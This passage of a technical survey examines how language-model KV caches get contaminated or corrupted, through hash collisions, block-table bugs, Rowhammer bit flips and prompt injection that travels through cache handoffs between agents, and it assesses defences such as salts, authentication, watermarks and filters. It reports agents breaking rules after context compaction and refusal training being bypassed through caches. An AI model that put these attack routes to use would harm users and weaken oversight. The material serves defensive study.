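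The same paper reports collisions between images. vLLM calculated an image's key from its pixel data but not its dimensions, so two images of different shapes could share a key. In a test, a moderation system meant to block pictures of dogs let one through because the server had already processed a distorted version of it. The attacker only needed to submit both images.

vLLM and AIBrix, another serving framework, addressed these faults by adding a secret random number to the hash calculation, so an attacker cannot prepare a collision in advance. vLLM later offered SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function in which finding any collision would take about $2^{128}$ attempts. Wu and colleagues put the added delay at 100 to 200 nanoseconds per token. SGLang was not vulnerable to text collisions because it finds shared prefixes with a search tree instead of hashed keys.

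### Bugs that mix up memory blocks

A server can also match the text correctly and then read the wrong memory. Serving engines usually divide the GPU memory for the cache into small blocks. A block table records which blocks belong to each request, and a counter tracks how many requests are using each block. When the counter reaches zero, the server can give the block to another request.

Cheong, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KVGuard*, describe a bug in SGLang that shows what can go wrong:

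1. A request that begins with "It is" finishes, and the server keeps the block for later reuse.
2. The bug causes the server to mark the block as free, although the cache still lists it under "It is".
3. A second request receives the block and overwrites it with the entries for "I see".
4. A third request begins with "It is". The server finds a match and supplies the entries for "I see".

The third request matches exactly, but it reads another request's text. The server does not crash or report an error, because every step uses valid memory.

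Cheong and colleagues collected 29 past bugs of this general kind from vLLM and SGLang and found 8 new ones with a tool that tracks who may use each block. Some of these bugs expose one user's text to another, while in others a request reads memory that the server never filled, which damages the answer without adding any content. The bugs can occur without an attacker, but most appear only when particular features are combined, such as streaming input and a method for speeding up decoding.

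Outsiders can trigger some faults of this type. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuzzer, a program that sends a server many valid requests with varied timing and overlap and watches for failures. In eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang, it found seven faults that corrupted shared state or broke the isolation between requests, and developers confirmed all seven. An attacker would need only ordinary access to a shared server and control over the timing of requests.

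To examine the effect of one fault, the researchers had Qwen3-8B solve each mathematics problem alone, alongside a harmless request, and alongside a request that triggered the fault. Only the last condition changed the answers, and the changed answers were usually fluent and well formatted but wrong.

However, the attacker could not control what the corrupted answer said. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the triggering request's text with two unrelated texts, each affected victim still received exactly the same corrupted output. The fault let one user damage another's answer, but not insert text into it. This is more like the incomplete cache loading that Zhang, Jing and colleagues found in vLLM with LMCache than like a planted instruction.

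### Memory faults

Hardware faults can change the cache even when the software has no bugs. In a Rowhammer attack, a program reads certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows, including rows that belong to other programs. Researchers have demonstrated this on ordinary and graphics memory. The attacker has to run code on the same physical machine as the victim's model, which a normal chatbot user cannot do.

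The misclassification attack in *CacheTrap* (2025) affects one request's temporary cache and does not spread to other users. It needs only a single flipped bit in a cached value. The attacker finds the position in advance, using a public model with the same architecture as the victim's.

In *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026) showed that a bit flip in the cache of a shared prefix can change the answers given to every user whose request begins with that prefix, without making the text look broken. The effect had not faded after 100 requests.

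A changed answer is not always wrong, so Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, used only questions that Qwen3-8B had already answered correctly. They flipped bits at 30 random positions in a system prompt's cached values and compared the model's answers before and after. The table shows the results for a flip that changes a number by 25% to 50%.

| Task | Answers that changed | Changed answers that were wrong | All answers that became wrong |
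|---|---|---|---|
| Programming (MBPP+) | 13% | 2.3% | 0.3% |
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 64% | 6% | 3.8% |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.5% | 59% | 0.3% |

The overall damage was small. Even without any flip, grouping requests differently on the server made 1.5% of the multiple-choice answers wrong. The harm fell almost entirely on questions that the model already sometimes got wrong when asked repeatedly.

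Such a flip adds no outside text, so it damages the cache without contaminating it in the strict sense. The attacker cannot choose what the wrong answers will contain. The attack requires a graphics card shared with the victim, a vulnerable type of memory, and disabled error correction. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated the flips in software and assumed that an attacker could hit the intended bit position.

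The same amount of damage has a much larger effect in the block table, because a flip there can redirect a request to another customer's entries. Wang, Boy and colleagues (2026) used this in two ways in *BlockJack*. If the flip affects the attacker's row of the table, the model's reply to the attacker can reveal what the victim wrote. If it affects the victim's row, the model answers the victim using context that the attacker supplied.

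The researchers tested the second kind on 248 medical scenarios based on patients' messages. They counted how often the redirected model recommended less urgent care than before in an answer that still seemed to fit the patient's question. This happened in 5.2% to 41.1% of cases, depending on the model and on which of five language models judged the answers. The range is wide, so the highest figure is a poor guide to the typical risk, but the result is worrying because a patient would have little reason to suspect these answers.

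This redirection is contamination in the strict sense, unlike a flip in a cached value, because the victim's request reads entries computed from someone else's text. The safeguards of exact prefix caching don't prevent it, because the server matches the text before it consults the block table.

Wang and colleagues carried out both kinds of attack on vLLM with real Rowhammer bit flips and reproduced them on SGLang and Sonar with simulated flips. The developers of vLLM and Sonar confirmed the problem and proposed patches that check whether each block belongs to the request before the model reads it.

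## What happens when agents pass their caches to one another?

An agent that receives another agent's cache may follow injected instructions that it would have ignored if it had read the text itself. In one test, a model trained to resist prompt injection obeyed 0.4% of injected instructions when it processed the text, and up to 44.2% when it answered from a cache that a smaller model had computed. Developers build these systems to exchange caches, so an injection can spread this way without a software fault, unlike the leaks between users of a shared server.

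### Why agents send caches

When agents communicate in text, the sender writes its message one token at a time, and the receiver then runs prefill on it. *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) introduced LatentMAS, which avoids both steps. In its sequential version, four copies of one model act as planner, critic, refiner and solver, and only the solver writes text.

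The other agents work in latent steps. In each step, the model uses a fixed linear map to convert the state from its last layer into something like a token embedding, and takes the result as its next input instead of choosing a token. Each step adds an entry to the cache, just as a token would.

The agent then passes on its whole cache. At every layer $l$, the receiver puts the sender's keys and values in front of its own:

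$$K^{(l)}=\big[K^{(l)}_{\text{sender}};\,K^{(l)}_{\text{receiver}}\big],\qquad V^{(l)}=\big[V^{(l)}_{\text{sender}};\,V^{(l)}_{\text{receiver}}\big].$$

When an agent receives another agent's cache, it attends to the sender's entries as if it had processed that context itself. Zou and colleagues report up to 14.6% higher accuracy for agents that pass caches than for single agents and agents that exchange text, with 71% to 84% fewer output tokens and about four times the speed. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, lists nine systems that send caches.

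Zou and colleagues describe the transfer as lossless, which has both advantages and drawbacks for security. If the sender has read a hostile page, that page can influence the receiver both directly and indirectly.

Passing caches between agents also makes failures harder to investigate. The receiver's cache depends on the sender's input and on latent steps that left no tokens, so an operator can't rebuild it from the visible conversation. The operator would have to save the sender's input and run the sender again.

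*Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) proposes sending only the positions that the receiver's query selects. This might close the direct route from a hostile page but leave the indirect one open.

### How much of the content does the receiver use?

A better benchmark score does not prove that the receiver uses what the sender learned. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (Cheng, Das and Ramnath, 2026) tested whether it does by swapping caches. The sender saw four invented names, each paired with an invented code word. The receiver saw only a question asking which name went with a certain code word. The table shows how often Qwen3-8B answered correctly in LatentMAS, over three runs of 500 questions.

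| Cache given to the receiver | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The right one | 100% |
| One computed from a list that could not answer the question | 24% |
| One from a different question | 11% |
| All zeros | 2% |

Guessing among four names would be right 25% of the time. The receiver did worse than that when given the cache from a different question, because it relied on that cache and gave the other question's answer in about 64% of cases.

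On ordinary benchmarks, where the receiver could solve the problem alone, the content of the cache hardly affected accuracy. Qwen3-8B solved 93.7% of school mathematics problems with the right cache and the same share with another problem's cache. On medical questions, using another question's cache lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points, while using a cache of zeros lowered it by 14.7. The model apparently benefited from having a well-formed cache, whatever it was about, whereas random numbers reduced accuracy to almost zero.

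In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that latent messages raised Qwen3-4B's score on harder mathematics problems by 15 points. Messages taken from a different problem still raised it by 8.3 points, so only the other 6.7 depended on the right content.

Other systems transfer less. Cheng and colleagues ran their list test on KVComm, which sent the cache from 11 of 36 layers, and the receiver answered correctly 32% of the time with the matching cache and 23% with a mismatched one. With C2C, which translates caches between different models, they detected no transfer of the list.

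A receiver therefore depends most on a cache when it has no other source for the information, such as when a subagent has read a web page for it. The benchmark results provide little evidence about attacks, because the mismatched caches contained ordinary problems and no instructions aimed at the receiver.

### When a specialist lies

In *When Latent Agents Lie*, Brito and Baquero (2026) studied agents that each hold only part of the evidence. A planner notes what evidence a question requires. Several specialists each read their own share, write a short public statement and send their full cache to a coordinator, which answers the question. A verifier can reject specialists, but it reads only their statements. The main test used Qwen3-4B and 65 questions from HiddenBench.

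Without an attack, the coordinator answered 22 questions correctly from the caches and 15 from the statements alone. With so few questions, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.5 to 23.1 percentage points. The advantage was clearer on 7,405 HotPotQA questions, where accuracy rose from 24.4% to 45.0% with caches. However, the text version sent only brief statements, so the two versions did not send the same information.

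The caches averaged 279 MB per question, which is about 1,900 tokens by the formula for entry size. As English text, those tokens would take up roughly 8 KB. The estimated response time was still shorter with caches, at 2.4 seconds compared with 3.0 seconds.

Brito and Baquero then made one specialist malicious for each question. In the first attack below, the specialist argued for a wrong answer. In the others, the researchers altered the cache entries from the specialist's latent steps and made a roughly equivalent change in the text version.

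| Attack | Correct answers, caches | Correct answers, text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 23% |
| Argue for a wrong answer | 23% | 32% |
| Replace entries with random numbers | 0% | 29% |
| Multiply entries by eight | 0% | 31% |
| Reverse the sign of entries | 35% | 28% |

The text version scored higher under every attack than without one, so we shouldn't read much into differences of ten points. The two drops to zero are far too large to be noise, but they are evidence only of disruption.

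The lying specialist is more relevant to contamination. The coordinator gave the attacker's answer to 27 of the 65 questions, although the drop in accuracy was not statistically significant. Brito and Baquero reran the coordinator on 16 questions with every combination of specialists. With all specialists present, it chose the attacker's answer five times, and the researchers attribute nearly all of this effect to the lying specialist.

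The verifier helped little. When some specialists lied, it rejected 122 specialists, 89 of whom were honest. When the attack altered the cache, the statements still looked plausible, and accuracy with the verifier was only about 15%.

A check on the size of the cached numbers did better at first, catching every specialist with random or multiplied entries and rejecting no honest ones. But an attacker with white-box access could optimise entries of normal size. The check caught none of these attacks, and the coordinator answered only five of 65 questions correctly.

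### An attack without its text

In *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) first attacked LatentMAS by putting adversarial text in the planner's prompt. The system's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 87.0% to 21.3%, even though a different agent gave the final answer.

They then tried to reproduce the effect without the text. They computed caches with and without it, reduced the differences to a single direction for each part of the cache they changed, and added these directions to clean caches as one agent handed over to the next. Changing both keys and values between the planner and the critic lowered accuracy to 43.4% with directions from a simple statistical method and to 13.3% with trained ones. For the statistical method, they also tried random directions of the same size, which left accuracy at 87.9%.

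One example suggests that the direction encoded a specific idea. In a problem about a calorie limit, the correct answer was 48 grams. Both the adversarial text and the added direction led the system to count only full servings and answer 0.

The published figures are the strongest from a search over layers and strengths, but the statistical method's directions kept 92% of their effect on new problems. This is contamination in the strict sense, because the altered cache reflects text that does not appear in the run. However, the attacker must be able to read and overwrite caches inside the system, and the experiments tried only to cause some wrong answer, rather than a specific one.

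### Handoffs between different models

*See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, but different models generally need a learned transformation. This transformation, called a mapper, turns the sender's cache into an approximation of the cache the receiver would have computed from the same text. Developers train the mapper on texts that both models have processed.

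Simple mappers remove the position encoding from the sender's keys, predict the receiver's keys and values from the sender's, and then add the receiver's position encoding. The mapper in *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) instead uses attention to read groups of the sender's layers and write groups of the receiver's.

*Latent-in-the-Middle* (Baser, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model's safety training still works after such a handoff. The study covered three model families and four types of mapper, with each mapper fitted once on web text and once on chats, for a total of 24 settings.

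In the prompt injection tests, the receiver was Meta-SecAlign-8B, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to ignore instructions in untrusted data. A smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, read the data and passed its cache to the receiver through a mapper. The attacker could only plant text in the data. The planted instruction was to print a fixed word in one benchmark and to complete a longer task, such as a coding request, in the other. The table shows how often the receiver complied.

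| Model that read the data | Model that answered | Fixed word | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defended 8B | Defended 8B | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| Undefended 8B | Undefended 8B | 34.7% | 24.8% |
| Undefended 8B, no mapper | Defended 8B | 31.9% | 19.7% |
| Undefended 3B, mappers fitted on web text | Defended 8B | 26.2–29.7% | 6.7–12.4% |
| Undefended 3B, mappers fitted on chats | Defended 8B | 1.9–44.2% | 10.6–20.1% |

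The third row is the most informative because it involves no mapper. The text was the same as in the first row, but another model had computed the cache, and the defended model behaved almost like the undefended one. The defence evidently depends mostly on how the model encodes untrusted text, so it offers little protection when another agent does the encoding. With the mapper in the last row, the model often refused the user's whole request, so the 1.9% is not a sign of resistance.

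The hostile text is still part of the agents' context, so this counts as ordinary prompt injection and not as contamination.

Cache handoffs can change a model's behaviour even without an attack. Baser and colleagues sent plain harmful requests through unmodified models and mappers. Compliance rose significantly in 13 of the 24 settings, by up to 24.6 percentage points. It fell in four of the eight Llama settings, though only two of those decreases held up when the models sampled their tokens. A mapper that preserves accuracy can therefore make a model refuse more or less often.

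Replacing the sender with a publicly available version whose refusal training had been removed raised compliance in all 24 settings, by 16 to 45 points. One such sender, a Qwen3-14B model, answered 187 requests that Qwen3-32B normally refused. Qwen3-32B answered 123 of them after receiving that model's cache. The sender's decision to comply seems to transfer through the cache, much like the stored conclusions in Li's experiments.

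### What authentication can prove

Brito and Baquero protect caches in transit with a message authentication code, a short value that the sender computes from a secret key, the cache, the sender's identity, the session, the model and the public statement. The receiver recomputes the code and rejects the cache if the two differ. In a replay of their experiments, the check accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. The replay used stored descriptions of the caches because the original runs had not kept the full data. Separate tests on actual cache data also detected changes to single values.

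Rejecting a cache means losing that specialist's evidence. With one specialist dropped per question, the coordinator still answered 34% of the HiddenBench questions correctly, compared with 19% when it used the specialist's public statement in place of the cache. On 100 HotPotQA questions, the two options were about equal, at 45% and 46%.

A valid code proves that the cache that arrived is the one the sender signed:

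$$C_{\text{received}}=C_{\text{sent}}.$$

It does not prove that

$$C_{\text{sent}}=KV(x^*),$$

where $x^*$ is the text that the receiver is authorised to work from. Suppose an honest subagent reads a web page with a hidden instruction, computes its cache correctly and signs it. The code is valid, and the instruction's influence arrives intact. The prompt injections in *Latent-in-the-Middle* needed no tampering in transit, so authentication would not have stopped them. Brito and Baquero likewise exclude compromised senders that sign their own malicious caches.

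### A watermark that survives too well

*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) hides a signal in the cache. The sender uses a secret key to make small changes to 16 of the 128 dimensions in each head's keys and values. A verifier with the secret key measures how strongly the expected pattern is present and accepts the cache if the score exceeds 0.01. Over 1,500 handoffs in LatentMAS, genuine caches scored at least 0.291, and checks with wrong secret keys scored at most 0.007. Accuracy did not change significantly on any of four benchmarks.

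The watermark is supposed to be fragile, so that harmful tampering destroys it. The published scores contradict this. Beheshti and Xu applied one of the attacks from *Out of Sight, Not Out of Mind* to watermarked caches:

| Change to the cache | Watermark score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Attack, strength 1 | 0.306 | 86.8% |
| Attack, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| Compression to 8-bit numbers | 0.296 | 93.0% |

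The paper counts the attacked caches as detected, but the verifier detected the watermark in them, so by the paper's own rule it would accept them. A stricter threshold would not solve the problem, because harmless compression lowers the score more than an attack that ruins nearly every answer does. To identify which layers an attacker changed, the paper compares each cache with its clean original, which a receiver would not have.

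The watermark is more useful against forged and replayed caches. When the key also depended on the question, the verifier accepted only one of 500 caches replayed from another question. The watermark can also reveal an agent that discards its input and makes up a new cache, because the new cache lacks the earlier agents' watermarks. It does not detect an agent that reads its input and passes on biased content under a valid watermark, and it would not detect an honest agent that had read an injection.

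Adding the watermark to a 14-token cache took 224 milliseconds, and checking it took 154. Beheshti and Xu say both times grow linearly with cache length. If they are strictly proportional to length, the two steps would together take about 27 seconds for a 1,000-token cache, though better code could reduce this considerably.

### Filtering and reading shared caches

Other defences change the content of the cache. *LCGuard* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) trains a filter that alters a cache before an agent sends it. A second model tries to reconstruct the sender's private inputs from the filtered cache, and the filter learns to prevent this while keeping what the task requires. On one privacy benchmark with four Qwen3-4B agents, the rate of successful attacks fell from 87.1% to 21.6%. The task score fell from 0.72 to 0.71, and helpfulness fell from 0.78 to 0.71.

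LCGuard is designed to protect secrets, not to remove injected instructions. An injected instruction that looks relevant to the task might well pass through, because the filter learns to preserve task-relevant information.

Baser and colleagues put their filter, HandoffGuard, on the receiving side. It adjusts the incoming cache so that the receiver replies as it would have if it had read the text itself. On long prompts, this adds a delay equal to 3.6% to 8.2% of the receiver's own prefill time. For senders that lacked refusal training and were used to train the filter, the standard version brought compliance with harmful requests to within 4.5 points of the normal rate. An attacker who knew the filter's weights could fine-tune the sender to get around even a stronger version, with success rates of 73% to 88%.

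The standard version reduced the success rate of prompt injection from 29.6% to 10.0%. The stronger version reduced it to zero, but only by refusing 94% of the inputs that contained an injection and 18% of clean ones. Neither version restored the model's ability to ignore the injected instruction and continue the user's task.

A receiver could also try to read the cache's contents. *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication* (2026) describes an audit that detected 93.1% of substituted facts in caches passed between two copies of Qwen3-4B, with false alarms on about 5% of unaltered messages. If 10 of 10,000 messages contained a substituted fact, the audit would catch about nine and raise about 500 false alarms. The test used synthetic messages with known types of facts, which are easier to check than arbitrary instructions.

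## Which agent deployments are exposed, and which defences work?

A deployment is exposed if the model can still read cache entries computed from a passage after the operator has removed that passage. This can happen in applications that carry one session's cache from turn to turn, and on servers that reuse the cache entries for a chunk of text regardless of what came before it. An agent that resends its whole transcript to a server with exact prefix caching is not exposed in this way unless the server has a fault. Rebuilding the cache from the authorised text always removes the contamination, but it doesn't undo what the agent wrote or saved in the meantime.

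| Deployment | Route for removed text | Evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript resent to a commercial API | None, if the provider matches exact prefixes | Public documentation only | Send the edited transcript |
| vLLM or SGLang with exact prefix caching | None, apart from faults and key collisions | Official documentation | Send the edited transcript |
| SGLang streaming session | Direct and indirect | Inferred from the documentation | Close the session and start again |
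| Transformers cache object kept between turns | Direct and indirect | 18 of 27 test cells flipped | Truncate or rebuild the cache |
| llama.cpp slot with default settings | None | Documentation and code | Send the edited transcript |
| llama.cpp with shifted chunks | Indirect | Inferred from the code | Turn the option off |
| Eviction or compaction that keeps later entries | Indirect | Tests with plain text and altered images | Recompute from the remaining text |
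| Chunk reuse between users | Indirect | Laboratory attacks | Separate users, or encode each chunk alone |
| Saved session cache used as memory | Direct and indirect | 25 of 63 cells in a test application | Delete it, or restore an earlier copy |

### Servers that compare the text

vLLM's cache keys make the clean-up automatic. Each block's key depends on the one before it, so it covers all the text up to the end of the block, according to vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*.

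If an application removes a tool result that starts right after token 5,000, and the server uses 16-token blocks, the first 312 blocks (4,992 tokens) still match and the server recomputes everything after them. The old entries may stay in memory for a while, but no key computed from the edited text matches them. Since version 0.11, vLLM has used SHA-256 by default, which prevents the easily found collisions described earlier. Operators can still choose a faster hash function that lacks this protection.

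SGLang's Session-Aware Radix Cache lets an application attach a session ID to its requests, but the server uses the ID only to decide which entries to keep when memory runs short. Each request must still contain the whole prompt, which the server matches against the cache as usual. Closing the session doesn't free its entries immediately, but this is harmless for the same reason as in vLLM.

The llama.cpp server keeps one cache per slot, and each slot holds one running conversation. *ADR 007*, a design note for the related project llama-cpp-ex, explains that the server compares a new request's tokens with the slot's earlier tokens and reuses only the common prefix. Zhang and Yang therefore group the server with vLLM and SGLang in their survey of default settings.

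Two options weaken this protection. Context shift makes room during long outputs by dropping old entries and moving later ones to earlier positions. It is off by default, according to Debian's *llama-server* manual page. With the other option, the server searches past the common prefix for chunks of text that match the old cache and shifts their entries to the new positions. If an application deletes a passage from the middle of a prompt, the text after it is such a chunk, so the server would do what Li and colleagues call delete-and-shift, which leaves the indirect route open.

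### Software that continues from a stored cache

Hugging Face's transformers library leaves the developer to manage the cache. The chat example in Hugging Face's *Cache strategies* passes the full message history to the model on every turn, along with the cache from the previous turn. Nothing in the loop checks that the cached tokens match the history, so this is less safe than resending a transcript to vLLM. The library adds new keys and values to whatever the cache already holds, even if it still holds entries for deleted messages.

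The same documentation contains a safer pattern for prompts with a shared opening. The program computes the opening's cache once and makes a fresh copy for each new prompt, so nothing from one prompt can reach the next. An agent could use the same method to save a checkpoint before it opens a web page.

SGLang also has an experimental mode that works like a retained handle. NVIDIA's *SGLang for Agentic Workloads* describes "streaming sessions" for subagents, the short-lived helpers that a main agent starts for one job. The first turn uses the ordinary prefix cache. On later turns, the server restores the session's stored entries directly, and in the examples the client sends only the new message. The session can only grow, because the mode does not support rewinding or branching.

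Deleting a tool result from an application's own records therefore doesn't remove it from the session. To remove it, the application has to close the session and open a new one with the cleaned text. Zhang and Yang's survey lists SGLang as safe because the survey covers the ordinary prefix cache, so a developer should check which mode an agent uses. The risk is temporary because the server frees a session's entries when the session closes or, by default, after 300 seconds without a request.

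### Eviction, shared chunks and saved copies

Cleaning the cache leaves less of it to reuse. *LMCache* (2025) reports, based on what its developers learned from business users, that cutting old text from the context is common and can halve the share of tokens found in the prefix cache. Methods that keep the cache entries after the cut avoid this loss, but those entries can still carry information from the removed passage.

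Agents can also drop old material by editing the text of their history. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) divides that history into labelled episodes and removes finished tool work by fixed rules, keeping the user's messages. A server with exact prefix caching would then recompute the cache for everything after a removed episode.

LMCache supports position-independent reuse but leaves it off by default. LMCache's *CacheBlend* gives the start-up option that enables it and explains that the software recomputes a small share of the tokens at the edges of each chunk. That default partly resolves the disagreement between *HIJACKKV* and *KV-Repurpose* about how common the vulnerable design is, but the number of operators who have turned it on is unknown.

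Copies of cache entries can also outlast a session. LMCache can write them to ordinary memory, local disks, Redis databases and S3-compatible storage, and LMSYS's *SGLang HiCache* (2025) describes similar tiers for SGLang. With exact matching, old copies waste space but do no harm, but restoring a cache that the application saved under a session's name brings back everything the session had read. According to MinIO's *llama.cpp + MemKV*, saved llama.cpp sessions survive a restart, either as local files or in a shared store.

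### What commercial providers disclose

Public documentation suggests that providers reuse a cache only where the new prompt exactly matches the start of an earlier one. Cloudflare says that a single changed token invalidates the cache from that point on, and vLLM's documentation lists OpenAI and Anthropic as users of prefix caching. If these descriptions are complete, an agent that resends an edited transcript gets a cache computed only from the edited text.

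Outsiders can't verify this, and the uncertainty is greatest when a provider keeps the conversation on its own servers and the agent sends only the new message. A developer who needs certainty after an incident can start a new conversation with the cleaned text. This should work unless the provider matches cached chunks regardless of their position, and there is no sign of that in the documentation cited here.

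### What each defence controls

Recomputing the cache from the remaining text is the only general remedy when a removed passage has already influenced other cache entries, because learned erasure restores the model's behaviour only on the kinds of question that researchers have tested. For a simple rollback, truncating the cache is enough. Neither recomputation nor truncation helps if the remaining text still contains the attack.

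Separating caches limits who a contaminated entry can affect. In vLLM, a request can carry a salt, an extra value included in the first block's key. All later keys depend on that one, so only requests with the same salt can share entries. SGLang has a comparable field, according to notes on its code by hungchun0201. An operator can give each customer a different salt, or use a separate one for work on untrusted documents.

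The documentation presents salts mainly as protection against timing attacks, in which an attacker sends guesses and watches for a faster reply, which suggests that another user has sent the same text. Separating customers by salt also stops an attacker from planting chunks for other customers, if the chunk store enforces the separation. It doesn't protect against contamination within one customer's session, because the agent and the malicious tool result share the same salt.

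Separation takes extra memory and computation. If 100 customers use the same 5,000-token system prompt with different salts, the server has to process it 100 times. With Llama-3.1-8B, the copies would fill 65.5 GB instead of 0.66 GB. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that turning off sharing between users can make the first output token take up to 14 times as long to arrive. The paper's system (unrelated to the CachePrune defence tested in *HIJACKKV*) shares only text that a detector classifies as free of personal data. This protects secrets, but a passage without personal data can still carry an attacker's instruction.

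NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* suggests a defence that takes less compute, which is to put a random session identifier right after the system prompt. All users then share the system prompt's cache entries, which no user's text can influence because the system prompt comes first, but different sessions share no entries after that point. This works only with exact prefix caching, because position-independent reuse would match later text regardless of the identifier.

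A provenance record lists what went into a cache entry. Because attention is causal, this includes every token the model could attend to when it computed the entry, and any token that influenced those. vLLM's keys already identify the preceding tokens, but not who wrote them. A key based only on a chunk's own text doesn't identify the preceding tokens either. KVBoost's *Cache Key Design*, the documentation of a small caching library, calls the resulting problem "cross-chunk attention contamination" and adds a second key for the preceding context. With a full record, an operator who discovers a malicious document could find and delete every entry whose record includes it. Authentication and watermarks can identify who sent a cache, but not the text it was computed from.

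With a record, a filter can also be run on the recorded sources, including the misleading text, which it never receives if it reads only the victim's request or only a stored response. The filter might still miss the attack, and a text filter can't read an instruction carried in an image's pixels.

The rollback tests showed that warnings in the prompt also fail, because nothing in the cache marks which entries the model should ignore.

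### Priorities for a multi-turn agent

The first priority is to enforce limits on dangerous actions outside the model. Zhang and Yang deliberately left such limits out of their test. Their agent could send the confidential summary to anyone, and only its instructions restricted it to the finance desk. A simple list of permitted recipients in the sending software would have blocked all 25 transfers. It would work equally well against ordinary prompt injection, which is much more common than cache contamination.

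After that, in rough order of importance:

1. Treat the transcript as the only record of the conversation. After any deletion, rollback or compaction, continue from a cache that the server rebuilds or matches from the edited text.
2. Record where each passage came from, and keep earlier versions of memory files. Without these, nobody can work out later what a malicious document affected.
3. Keep position-independent reuse off for material that different users or untrusted sources can influence. If the savings are too large to give up, encode each document alone.
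4. Store safety rules outside the part of the context that the agent compacts.

Most agents need no new software for the first item because they already resend their transcripts. The item matters most to developers who build their own session handling for speed.

### A malicious tool result, found five turns later

Suppose an agent manages payments to suppliers. At turn 12 it looks up a supplier, and the tool result contains a false notice of a new bank account. At turn 13 the agent writes a payment plan that uses this account, and at turn 14 it saves the account number in a memory file. At turn 15 the user adds a rule that the agent must ask before paying more than \$5,000. The agent reads a contract at turn 16, and at turn 17 a monitoring tool flags the notice.

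Clearing the cache is the obvious technical response, but on its own it achieves nothing. The next prefill processes the same transcript and produces the same entries. Other partial clean-ups fail too:

| What the operator clears | How the false account returns |
|---|---|
| The cache | The model reads the tool result again |
| The cache and the tool result | The payment plan still names the account |
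| The cache, the tool result and the plan | The memory file supplies the account number |
| All of that text, but not a retained cache | The model attends to entries for the deleted text |

A full clean-up has to deal with all of these in the right order. If the operator rebuilds the cache while the memory file still contains the account number, the agent may load the number into the new cache.

1. Stop all payments, and save a copy of the transcript, the memory files and the logs for the investigation.
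2. Remove the tool result and everything the agent wrote from turn 12 onwards. Keep the user's messages, but check whether any of them respond to the false plan.
3. Restore the memory file from before turn 12. Review any summaries or long-term memories that the software has saved since then.
4. Discard the session's cache and build a new one from the cleaned text. If the server shares chunks, delete those computed after the tool result.
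5. Run the lost turns again, this time with the correct bank details from a trusted source.
6. Look for effects outside the conversation, such as queued payments, edited files, and messages or caches sent to other agents.

Step 4 happens automatically when an agent resends its transcript to vLLM, but the developer has to do it explicitly when the agent uses a transformers cache object. Steps 2 and 3 need human judgement in both cases. The contract from turn 16 is probably harmless and can stay, but the agent's notes on it may mention the false account.

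Going straight back to turn 11 would be quicker and would leave the agent with the right account number, but it would also delete the payment limit the user set in turn 15.

### When compaction removes a safety rule

Ordinary compaction can cause the same loss without anyone noticing. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested agents that had to follow a rule given earlier in the conversation, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. The software then summarised the history, and the user asked for something the rule prohibited. Chen ran each of nine tasks three times per model and condition. The table shows how often the agent broke the rule.

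| Model | Never given the rule | Rule in full context | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All models | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Chen notes that DeepSeek did worse after compaction than if it had never had the rule. That difference comes from about six of 27 runs and could be chance. The overall rise from 0% to 30% is much better supported, and a larger test of five of the models found an increase of 37 percentage points.

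Agents broke the rule because the summary left it out. On the five models where a language model checked the summaries, agents broke the rule in 38% of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when the summary kept it. Chen also gave GLM-5.1 a summary without the rule, and the model broke the rule 60% of the time. Putting the rule back into the same summary reduced this to 0%.

GLM's good score in the table reflects the summaries it writes. On the five tasks with company-specific rules, it broke the rule in 53% of runs when it worked from DeepSeek's summaries and 7% when it worked from its own. Violations rose by 50 points for company-specific rules but only 6 points for general safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, because models often refuse requests that violate those norms even without a rule.

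The summaries in the main test were deliberately short, which probably raised the violation rates. When Chen lowered the summary limit from 300 words to 15, violations rose from 7% to 28%. But LangMem, a summarising component in actual use, also had violations in 95% of 20 runs with DeepSeek and 70% with GLM.

Repeated compaction makes the loss worse. *The Compaction Cliff* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer found only 10% of safety-critical rules survived five rounds. A second summary of their work, *What Compaction Destroys*, reports that 53% survived one round in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. If every round kept 53% of the remaining rules, only 4% would be left after five, so the rules that survive the first round seem somewhat more durable.

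Agents can also stop following rules that are still in the context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, compliance with prohibitions fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. Chen's agents never broke a rule that was still in the context, but their conversations were fairly short.

An attacker can make this loss more likely by placing text in a tool result that influences the summary. Across all seven models, Chen's fixed versions of this attack did no more damage than plain compaction, at 26% and 28%. Choosing the most effective of several wordings for each model worked much better. Claude, which had resisted the fixed injection completely, then broke company-specific rules in 65% of runs. Marking outside content as untrusted helped against neither plain compaction nor the injection, because a warning about that content can't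 restore text the summary has dropped.

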